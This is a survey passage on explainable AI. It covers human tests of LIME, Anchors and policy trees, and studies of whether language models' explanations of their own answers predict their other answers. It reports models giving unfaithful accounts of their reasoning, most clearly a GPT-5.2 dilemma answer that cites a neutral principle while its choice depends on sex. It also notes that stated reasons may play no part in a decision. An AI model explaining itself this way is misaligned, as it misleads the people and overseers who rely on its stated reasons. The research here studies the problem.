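Knowledge of a subject can mislead people when a model behaves oddly. Weld and Bansal describe a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because they had been getting prompt and aggressive treatment. A doctor who relied on medical knowledge would expect the model to predict a higher risk. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tested people on two models of apartment prices, one with two attributes and one with eight. For an apartment that cost 649,000, the models predicted 1,190,000 and 1,099,550. Anyone who knew the market well would have guessed far too low for both models.

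Hase and Bansal balanced the cases in their test, so the model was wrong on half of them, compared with about one in six ordinary census records. The scores therefore measure whether people learned how the model behaves, but not how often they would predict its decisions correctly in everyday use.

### Anchors against LIME

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) compared the rules their method produces with LIME's weights. They tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two tasks used tables of data, one to predict income and the other to predict whether released prisoners would be rearrested. The students browsed ten of the model's predictions, then tried to predict its output on ten new cases. They predicted again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. In another task, they predicted a program's answers to questions about two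 photographs.

The students were supposed to answer only if they were very confident, and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows what share of the questions they answered and how often those answers were right. Multiplying the two gives the approximate share of all questions they got right.

| Task and number of explanations | LIME: answered | LIME: right when answered | LIME: right out of all | Anchors: answered | Anchors: right when answered | Anchors: right out of all |
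|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 43.1% | 100% | 43% |
| Income, two | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% |
| Rearrest, one | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Rearrest, two | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% |
| First photograph | 71.5% | 57.5% | 41% | 31.9% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Second photograph | 54.2% | 76.3% | 41% | 27.3% | 98.9% | 27% |

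Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise how often the answers were right. With Anchors, the students were right at least 93% of the time in five of the six comparisons. With LIME, the figure varied widely, and for the first photograph it was below the 61.5% students achieved with no explanation. Anchors was also faster to use. After one explanation, a prediction about income took an average of 13 seconds with Anchors and 28.5 with LIME.

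But in all six comparisons, the students got more questions right in total with LIME than with Anchors, because they answered more of them. They also tended to make more mistakes with LIME. After seeing one explanation of the income model, they gave wrong answers to about 28% of the questions with LIME and to none with Anchors.

Suppose one person knows only that the lender's tree refuses people with under two years in the job and an income under 60. He can correctly predict 220 refusals but can't predict the decisions for the other 780 applicants. Another person believes that the tree refuses everyone who earns under 60 and approves everyone else. She is right about 770 applicants and wrong about 230. Her method is better unless her 230 wrong predictions do more harm than her 550 extra correct ones do good.

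The round without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the later improvement. Practice doesn't explain the difference between the two methods, since students used both at the same stages.

### Five methods under stricter controls

Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question, so that explanations covering only a few cases would not have an advantage. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, and tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods:

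- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that leads from the case to one with the opposite decision.
- Prototype uses a different model, which classifies each case by its most similar stored example and shows that example as the explanation.
- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how changes to up to 32 cases would affect the model's output, first without explanations of the original predictions and then with them.

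This table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results group the responses by dataset, and the last two group them by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
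| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on the census records and Prototype's in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average. The margins of error were also wide, between 8 and 13 points either way, so the tests could have missed useful effects. Hase and Bansal also advise caution.

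They attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, because the second round added nothing else. However, the students also saw the examples and questions for a second time, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Practice probably didn't help much, since several of the changes are close to zero or negative.

LIME did better than Anchors on the census records, which is consistent with Ribeiro and colleagues' results. The difference is well within the margins of error. It is also what one would expect from the change of measure, because students in the earlier study got more questions right in total with LIME.

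A rule that gives a sufficient condition doesn't help people predict what a model will do when that condition isn't met. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model judged a review favourable that began "A bittersweet film", and Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the rule no longer applied. The model judged the altered review unfavourable, but only 7 of 13 students' responses across all the methods were correct. Similarly, if the lender's first applicant knew only that her income and short time in the job were enough for a refusal, she couldn't tell what would happen if she stayed in the job for two years.

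Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype helped only in the counterfactual test because people need to see its explanations next to the case they are judging.

### Showing people the whole policy

All these methods explain one decision at a time. A robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, can sometimes be a decision tree small enough to read in full. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested such trees with a robot that helps a player build a house in Minecraft. The robot used one tree to infer what the player was doing and another to choose its own next action. Each tree had only four leaves, but the second changed as the building progressed.

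In the first experiment, 48 people watched three recorded episodes of about ten minutes each. They got no explanation in one episode, a short phrase giving the outputs of the robot's policy in another, and the trees with the active path highlighted in the third. Every two minutes, they answered questions about what was happening, how the robot made decisions and what it would do. The questions about what it would do included both forms of simulation test, asking for the robot's next action and for its action if the inputs were different.

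Both the phrases and the trees helped people understand how the robot made decisions. Only the trees significantly improved people's answers about what it would do, compared with no explanation. This is roughly what we would expect from the distinction between justification and teaching, because the phrase described the current decision while the trees also covered other situations. But Paleja and colleagues don't report that people predicted significantly better with the trees than with the phrases, so the experiment doesn't establish that the trees were better for prediction.

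In the second experiment, 30 other people built the house with the robot as quickly as they could. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built it alone. The novices finished sooner with the short phrases than with no explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. The experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when they saw both trees instead of only the one that chose the robot's actions.

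The researchers think that reading the explanations took the experts more time than it saved, perhaps because the robot already behaved much as they expected. This is plausible, but the groups were small and were divided based on a preliminary look at the data. The two experiments also involved different people, so it isn't known whether the builders slowed by the trees could predict the robot better.

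### One policy in four formats

People may find one description of a policy easier to apply than another, even if both are complete and correct. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car. They described its policy in four ways: a decision tree with up to three tests per path, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a short program of if-else statements. All four held in the same situations, so any difference in results had to come from the presentation.

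The researchers recruited 231 people online and gave each person one of the explanation formats. Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four short clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. Afterwards they were shown an explanation and answered the same four questions. They also rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate a score that rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident mistakes.

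People got about 1.1 more of the four questions right with the tree than with the paragraph, and about 1.3 more than with the simplified text. On the measure that included confidence, both the tree and the program led to more improvement than the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text more useful than either the tree or the program.

The tree may have helped more because a reader can follow a single path and ignore the rest, while someone reading a paragraph has to find the relevant conditions, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. The simplified text compared more favorably with the tree and the program among people with little computer science experience than among those with more. It isn't clear whether the less experienced people predicted better with the text or whether it was only a smaller disadvantage for them. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any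 computer science experience, so the tree's overall lead would be hard to explain if the others had predicted better with the text.

As in Hase and Bansal's study, no group answered the questions a second time without an explanation. Some of the improvement in every format could therefore come from practice, but practice wouldn't explain the differences between formats. Four questions are also very few for measuring how well someone understands a policy.

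### Feeling that one understands

People's own reports of whether an explanation helped them are unreliable, though asking for them is much easier than testing people. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how people without technical training form an idea of a whole model from SHAP explanations of single decisions. They observed 40 people in supervised sessions and ran a separate online study with 107 crowd workers. Participants felt they understood the model less well after their understanding was examined. Chromik and colleagues relate this to the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it in detail.

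The lender's second applicant could easily have this experience. Her positive SHAP score for time in the job might make her feel that she understands how the tree uses that feature, until someone asks whether another year in the job would get her the loan. She would probably answer, incorrectly, that it would.

A difficult test can lower the confidence even of people who have understood a lot, so a fall in confidence doesn't by itself prove that the original confidence was too high. Comparing people's ratings with their predictions gives better evidence. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 changed the chance of a correct answer by between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage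 points. On the census records, Composite had the second-highest average rating but improved predictions by only 0.3 points.

People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them predict a model better. Of the 26 students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study, 21 preferred Anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with it. Even the two who expected to be more precise with LIME were more precise with Anchors. However, the students answered more questions correctly in total with LIME, so their preferences match their results only when the measure is precision.

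### Choosing which cases to explain

People might have learned more from the explanations in these studies if the researchers had selected them for that purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with simulated users, programs that applied the rules from Anchors without making mistakes. For one model of the rearrest data, a rule from a randomly chosen case covered 4.8% of the test cases on average. When a program chose the rules to cover as many cases as possible together, ten rules covered about half, though real people would have to remember all ten.

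Researchers can choose examples in the same way, even without stating reasons. Sheh and Monteath put single examples at the weak end of their range of teaching explanations, and robotics researchers try to select more instructive ones. Each example shows a situation and what the robot does in it, and people have to infer the robot's policy.

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, define a person's knowledge of a robot as the share of situations in which they would predict its action correctly:

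*K* = (1/|*S*|) Σ 1[π_R(*s*) = π_U(*s*)].

Here *S* is the set of situations, π_R is the robot's policy and π_U is the policy the person believes it has. The expression in brackets is 1 when the two policies agree and 0 otherwise. This is the fidelity of a surrogate, with the person's mental model of the robot as the surrogate.

Their program, AI Teacher, starts with a list of policies the person might think the robot follows and a probability for each. After an example, it multiplies each policy's probability by how likely the robot would be to act as shown if it followed that policy, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. It then searches for the sequence of examples that should raise the person's expected knowledge the most.

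Suppose a new employee at the lender thinks that three policies are equally likely: the actual tree, a rule that refuses only incomes under 60, and a rule that refuses only people with under two years in the job. These would correctly predict 100%, 77% and 71% of the decisions on the 1,000 applicants, so his expected knowledge is 82.7%. The first applicant's refusal fits all three and teaches him nothing. There are two more useful examples:

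- The tree approves someone with an income of 80 and one year in the job. This rules out the job rule and raises his expected knowledge to 88.5%.
- It also approves someone with an income of 45, four years in the job and a debt ratio of 0.3. This rules out the income rule and leaves only the tree.

The order matters if there is time for only one example, because showing the second one alone would raise his expected knowledge to just 85.5%.

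This works only if the list includes what the employee believes. He might think the lender refuses only people who have both a low income and under two years in the job. That rule fits all three examples but is wrong about 150 applicants, who have high debts, low incomes and at least two years in their jobs. A teacher who hadn't considered that rule would stop giving examples too soon.

### What people learned from chosen examples

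Qian and Unhelkar tested 24 people on three simulated robots, which performed rescues, moved around a room and sorted waste. For each robot, the participants could see 25 examples. With one robot, a program called AI Teacher chose all the examples. With another, the participants chose all of them, by setting up a situation and asking what the robot would do. With the third, they could divide the 25 between AI Teacher's choices and their own. They then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations.

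The average score was 75%, but nobody took the test without seeing examples, so it is unclear how much of that score participants could have achieved without them. Many people found the waste-sorting robot intuitive, even though it had about 80,000 possible situations. Several found the robot that moved around a room the hardest, even though it had only 400, apparently because it sometimes drove backwards. The number of situations may therefore matter less than how far a robot's behavior departs from what people expect.

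Qian and Unhelkar conclude that letting people choose some of the examples works better than choosing all of them for the learner. On the waste-sorting robot, people who chose some of the examples scored 90% on average, and people who chose none scored 68%. Across all three robots, however, the teaching method had no statistically significant effect on predictions. The program that chose all the examples also used an older selection method than AI Teacher's, so the comparison changed two things at once. People who chose every example did about as well as those who shared the task with AI Teacher. This gives some support to Weld and Bansal's view that explanations should be interactive, so that people can keep asking until they are satisfied.

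The most informative examples may not be the best ones for people. In AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), Lee, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a delivery robot that takes a short detour around mud but drives through it if the detour is too long. A few well-chosen trips could show how long a detour it will take. But when he and his colleagues chose the demonstrations that revealed the most about a robot's decisions, people found them overwhelming and did poorly on tests.

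*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested two ways of choosing demonstrations. The first, scaffolding, introduces one trade-off at a time and keeps successive demonstrations similar. The second estimates what the person currently expects and chooses a demonstration that differs from it by a manageable amount. Scaffolding had no effect. The second method improved people's performance on difficult tests but worsened it on easy ones, so an average over all the tests could have hidden both effects.

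Lee's later method tests people between groups of demonstrations. If someone gives a wrong answer, the program uses that answer to identify the misunderstanding, then chooses a new demonstration or test to correct it. Lee reports that the gap between people's answers and the best possible behaviour on a final set of tests was 43% smaller with this method than with a sequence of demonstrations fixed in advance. This doesn't mean that they made 43% fewer mistakes, since some mistakes are worse than others.

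The lender could teach its new employee in the same way. If he predicts approval for someone with an income of 45, four years in the job and a debt ratio of 0.5, his answer shows that he is using a mistaken rule that fits the first three examples. Telling him that the tree refuses this applicant is enough to eliminate that rule.

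## Language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model can explain its own decisions in ordinary sentences. These explanations have no fixed form, unlike a path through a decision tree or a list of SHAP scores, so they often contain general statements that apply to other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions.

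An explanation can mislead in this way even if everything in it is true. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. But it answered no when Chen and colleagues asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

The lender's tree can't contradict its own paths, because it applies the same tests to every applicant. But a language model produces each answer separately, and nothing requires it to follow a rule it stated in an earlier conversation. Researchers distinguish a chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer and which can affect that answer, from a post-hoc explanation, which it writes after the answer is fixed.

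### Scoring an explanation by follow-up questions

Chen and colleagues define counterfactual simulatability as how well people can use an explanation of one answer to infer a model's answers to related questions. It is a simulation test adapted to free-form text, and it works like this:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions that it seems to settle.
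3. People infer from the explanation how the first model would answer each new question. If the explanation implies no answer, the researchers drop the question.
4. The first model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the inferred ones.

The explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions, *C*\*, for which the inferred answer *h*(*x′*) matches the actual answer *o*(*x′*):

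precision = (1/|*C*\*|) Σ 1[*h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)].

An explanation is more general if it lets a reader predict the model's answers to a more varied set of questions. Chen and colleagues compare pairs of these questions by wording or meaning, and define generality as one minus the average similarity. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to questions about more people and more kinds of meat.

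These two scores resemble precision and coverage for rules, but they aren't based on a population of real cases. A program chooses the questions, and generality measures how different they are from one another, not how common they are. An explanation that determined the answers to only three questions would count as highly general if those questions were very different.

Suppose the lender replaces its tree with a language model that happens to make exactly the same decisions. It refuses the first applicant (income 45, one year in the job, debt ratio 0.3) and explains that "an income of 45 is too low". A program then writes five follow-ups:

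| Income | Years in the job | Debt ratio | Decision the explanation implies | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse | refuse |
| 30 | 1 | 0.5 | refuse | refuse |
| 45 | 10 | 0.6 | refuse | refuse |
| 45 | 4 | 0.3 | refuse | approve |
| 80 | 1 | 0.3 | none | approve |

The last follow-up doesn't count, so the explanation's precision is three in four. The same explanation would have scored worse if the program had written more questions about people with low debts and long employment.

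People also disagree about what an explanation implies. One model justified its answer that a monkey would not outlive a human by giving the average lifespan of each. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. To reduce this disagreement, Chen and colleagues asked annotators whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and let them fill gaps with common knowledge. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" therefore implies that pigs can, since pigs are commonly known to be omnivores. Even so, the annotators' agreement was only moderate on one task and fair on the other.

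### Precise explanations and plausible ones

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning. In the other task, the model chooses which of two replies to an online post people preferred. People inferred the answers for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 did so for the preference task. These were the precision scores:

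| | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Someone relying on GPT-4's explanations of factual answers would have been wrong about one follow-up in five or six. Chen and colleagues expected chains of thought to be more precise than explanations written after the answer, because the model writes them first, but found no clear difference. To check their method, they made a model explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can detect bad explanations.

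More plausible explanations were no better for predicting a model's other answers. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how factually correct and coherent each explanation was, and these ratings had a correlation of at most about 0.02 with precision. Different people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't explain a result so close to zero. They conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make them more precise.

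The experiment has no round without explanations. The models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so people who knew the facts might have come close to the average precision of 79.8% without reading the explanations.

### Explanations of summaries and medical advice

No explanation could let a reader predict the exact wording of a paragraph-long output. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into small units of information. If a model explains that its summary of a news article includes the key event and a quotation, a reader can expect both in its summary of another article that contains them. Precision is the share of the expected units that appear in the new output.

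They applied this to news summaries and to answers to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. When people scored GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, precision was 81% to 89% for summaries but 51% to 59% for medical advice. In a larger test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, scored by GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 66% to 93% for summaries and 46% to 66% for medical advice.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills better than they explain answers that depend on stored knowledge. One new detail can also change medical advice a great deal. Someone who gets chest pain during exercise might get advice about warming up, but if they mention a new caffeine supplement, they might be told to stop taking it.

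The difference between the tasks may be smaller than these figures suggest. The prompt for summaries required abstract explanations and warned against specific ones, so the explanations contained elements such as "the key event", which almost any summary includes. Predictions made with the explanations were again not compared with predictions made without them. For medical advice, annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had split only 57% of the explanations correctly, so some apparent failures may be scoring errors.

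In one check, the researchers included the original explanation in the prompt for the model's new output, and precision rose to 100%. They take this as evidence that the score measures whether a model follows its explanation. The result also suggests that a company could make its model's stated reasons hold in later cases by putting them in the prompt as instructions.

### Asking a model for its own decision boundary

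A refused applicant may ask what would have changed the decision. To answer correctly, a language model has to describe a change that would reverse its own decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on this. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1,500,000, or whether a patient had heart disease. They then had to alter the case so that their own prediction would reverse.

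Each dataset had between two and four attributes and contained every possible combination of their values, at most 1,936 cases. The researchers got each model's prediction for every case, which gave them a complete map of its boundary. They could then check whether a suggested change was valid, meaning that it reversed the prediction in a fresh conversation, and how much larger it was than necessary:

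excess distance = *d*(*z*, *z′*) − *d*(*z*, *z*\*).

Here *z* is the original case, *z′* is the model's suggestion and *z*\* is the nearest case with the opposite prediction. The distance *d* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

When the prompt asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually suggested changes that were valid but far too large. OpenAI's o3 suggested a valid change every time, but with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above the threshold, it suggested the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

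When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the suggestions were usually too small. For income, the models' average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the nearest reversal in only 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9% with the first prompt.

Neither kind of answer would help the lender's first applicant. "You would be approved with an income of 500 and 30 years in the job" is true, but she can't work out the threshold of 60 from it. "You would be approved with an income of 48" sounds more useful but is false.

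Mayne and colleagues found that unstable predictions were not the main cause, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3's failed suggestions for income still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. Poor arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for o3, which picked the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. But 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 contained no attempt to predict the model's own answer to the altered case, and they often referred to the boundary of some other model. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised the model's validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

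### How much an explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, reached a more favourable result. It collected explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second case that differed in at most two attributes. They made each prediction once with only the first answer and once with the explanation as well.

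The cases came mostly from real records, which avoids the implausible combinations that a program can produce when it invents follow-ups. The seven datasets covered health, business and moral dilemmas and supplied 1,000 pairs of cases each. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

normalised gain = (*A*(with) − *A*(without)) / (1 − *A*(without)).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they have supplied 10 of the 30 points still available, so the normalised gain is 33%.

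Every model's explanations helped on average. They raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%. The normalised gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some combinations of model and dataset showed no detectable benefit.

The average also includes some seriously misleading explanations. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, even though the principle it had given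 didn't mention sex and implied letting the car continue again.

Such concealment doesn't seem to account for most of the failures. In the income data, explanations were more often misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

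Randomness is another possible cause, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a single run should not count as definitive evidence about self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness for two models by repeating the questions many times. Even a predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most common answer could have achieved a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains some, but not most, of the shortfall.

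### Explanations written by a different model

A self-explanation might help simply because it is a sensible account of the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Normalised gain from its own explanations | From another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
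| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. But the advantage is small. Explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. Perhaps different models weigh the facts of a medical record in similar ways, so a good explanation of one model's answer is usually a fair explanation of another's.

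Which model wrote the explanation may not matter much to someone who wants to predict decisions. It matters more to someone checking whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, because another model might explain the decision with an acceptable reason that played no part in it.

### People and programs as predictors

All five predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both programs and people on altered StrategyQA questions, first without explanations and then with them. Explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. They raised a stronger model's accuracy, which was higher to begin with, by about 15 points.

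The 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers improved much less, from 61.4% to 63.4% correct. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their small sample limits what they can detect. Their claim that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy therefore seems too strong. People's average confidence in their predictions, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

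The language models were also a poor guide to what people would predict. On the questions that both answered, a model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but their annotators only had to decide what an explanation logically implied.

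Participants' written comments suggest when explanations help. One participant read that the National School Lunch Program provides free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. This worked because the question depended on a fact stated in the explanation. Another participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations also helped little when the follow-up question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned.

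### Whether the results conflict

These studies gave the explanations quite different jobs:

| Study | What the explanation had to do | Comparison without explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Imply answers to questions written by a program | No | Right for 77% to 93% |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Imply parts of new summaries or medical advice | No | 66% to 93% for summaries, 46% to 66% for advice, in the larger test |
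| Mayne and colleagues, 2025 | Give the smallest change that reverses the answer | Not applicable | Exactly right in 14.9% of cases |
| Mayne and colleagues, 2026 | Help programs predict answers about similar cases | Yes | Normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5% |
| Hong and Roth | Help people predict answers to altered questions | Yes | Accuracy up from 61.4% to 63.4% |

The percentages are not comparable. A precision of 80% can include many answers that people would have predicted without the explanation, while a normalised gain of 33% counts only the improvement from seeing it. Chen and colleagues also left out questions that the explanation didn't settle, whereas the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues required a prediction for every case.

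The two studies by Mayne and colleagues seem to conflict most directly, but an explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the lender's language model explains that it refused the first applicant because of her low income and short time in the job, and that her debts made no difference. A predictor has to work out its decisions in three similar cases:

- With an income of 80 and everything else unchanged, the model would approve her.
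- With four years in the job and everything else unchanged, it would approve her.
- With a debt ratio of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, it would refuse her.

Someone who knew only that the model had refused her might predict refusal all three times and be right once. With the explanation, they could get all three right, a normalised gain of 100%. But the explanation doesn't mention the threshold of 60, and the same model might fail completely if she asked for the smallest rise in income that would get her the loan. Knowing which attributes matter is often enough to improve predictions about large changes, but advice about a small change requires knowing how the model uses those attributes.

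Results for one model or subject may not apply to another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested several structured kinds of self-explanation and found that their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect the model's reasoning, depended heavily on the model and the dataset. It also cautioned that there was no reason to trust free-form explanations more, since its consistency checks couldn't evaluate them. Follow-up tests can now evaluate free-form explanations by their consequences, but the gap between 6.0% for moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes is another reason for caution in applying results from one subject to another.

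### Giving one model's reasoning to another

An explanation can also generalise from one model to others. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave models a chain of thought that another model had written for the same problem, in place of their own. They first used another program to remove any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 medical calculations, the rate at which pairs of models gave the same answer rose from 25% to 66%.

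Some of this agreement was on wrong answers, because a mistaken chain of thought could lead several models to the same mistake. Further training can also increase agreement without increasing accuracy. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on these problems, agreement among five other models given its chains of thought rose from 11% to 39%, while those models' accuracy went from 30% to 29%.

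This experiment gives the same question to different models, so it doesn't test whether an explanation predicts one model's answers to other questions, as a teaching explanation must. If five loan officers read the reasoning behind the first applicant's refusal and all refuse her too, the reasoning is easy to follow, but their agreement doesn't show what the original model will do with the second applicant.

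Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate chains of thought from four sources. The ones that produced more agreement between models tended to get better ratings. But the raters judged how clear the reasoning was and didn't predict anything. Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that clearer explanations predict better.

### Simplified models of a network's internals

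Researchers can study the calculations inside a model instead of relying on its explanations of its own answers. Networks contain too many numbers to read, so researchers often simplify these values first, for instance by combining them into a few dimensions or sorting them into clusters. The simplified version is a kind of surrogate built from the network's own values.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications still match the network on unfamiliar inputs. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on controlled tasks including code completion and strings of correctly paired brackets. They then compared each network with its simplified version on data like the training data and on systematically different data.

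The simplified versions were consistently more faithful on familiar data than on new data. In some of the new cases, the network gave the right output and its simplified version didn't, so someone relying on the simplified version would underestimate the network. In others, the simplified version did better, so that person would expect correct outputs where the network makes mistakes.

This can happen in the lender example. Suppose a network makes the same decisions as the tree, and one of its internal values indicates whether an applicant's debt ratio is above 0.4. If researchers study the network using only the 600 applicants with lower ratios, this value never changes, so a method that keeps only the values that vary most will drop it. The simplified network then approves anyone who has an income of at least 60 or has been in the job for at least two years, and refuses everyone else.

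For those 600 people, it matches the full network every time. Among the 400 with higher debts, it wrongly approves the 150 who have low incomes and at least two years in the job, so its fidelity in this group falls to 62.5%. The researchers could see every number inside the network, but they could have found this error only by testing it on applicants with higher debts.
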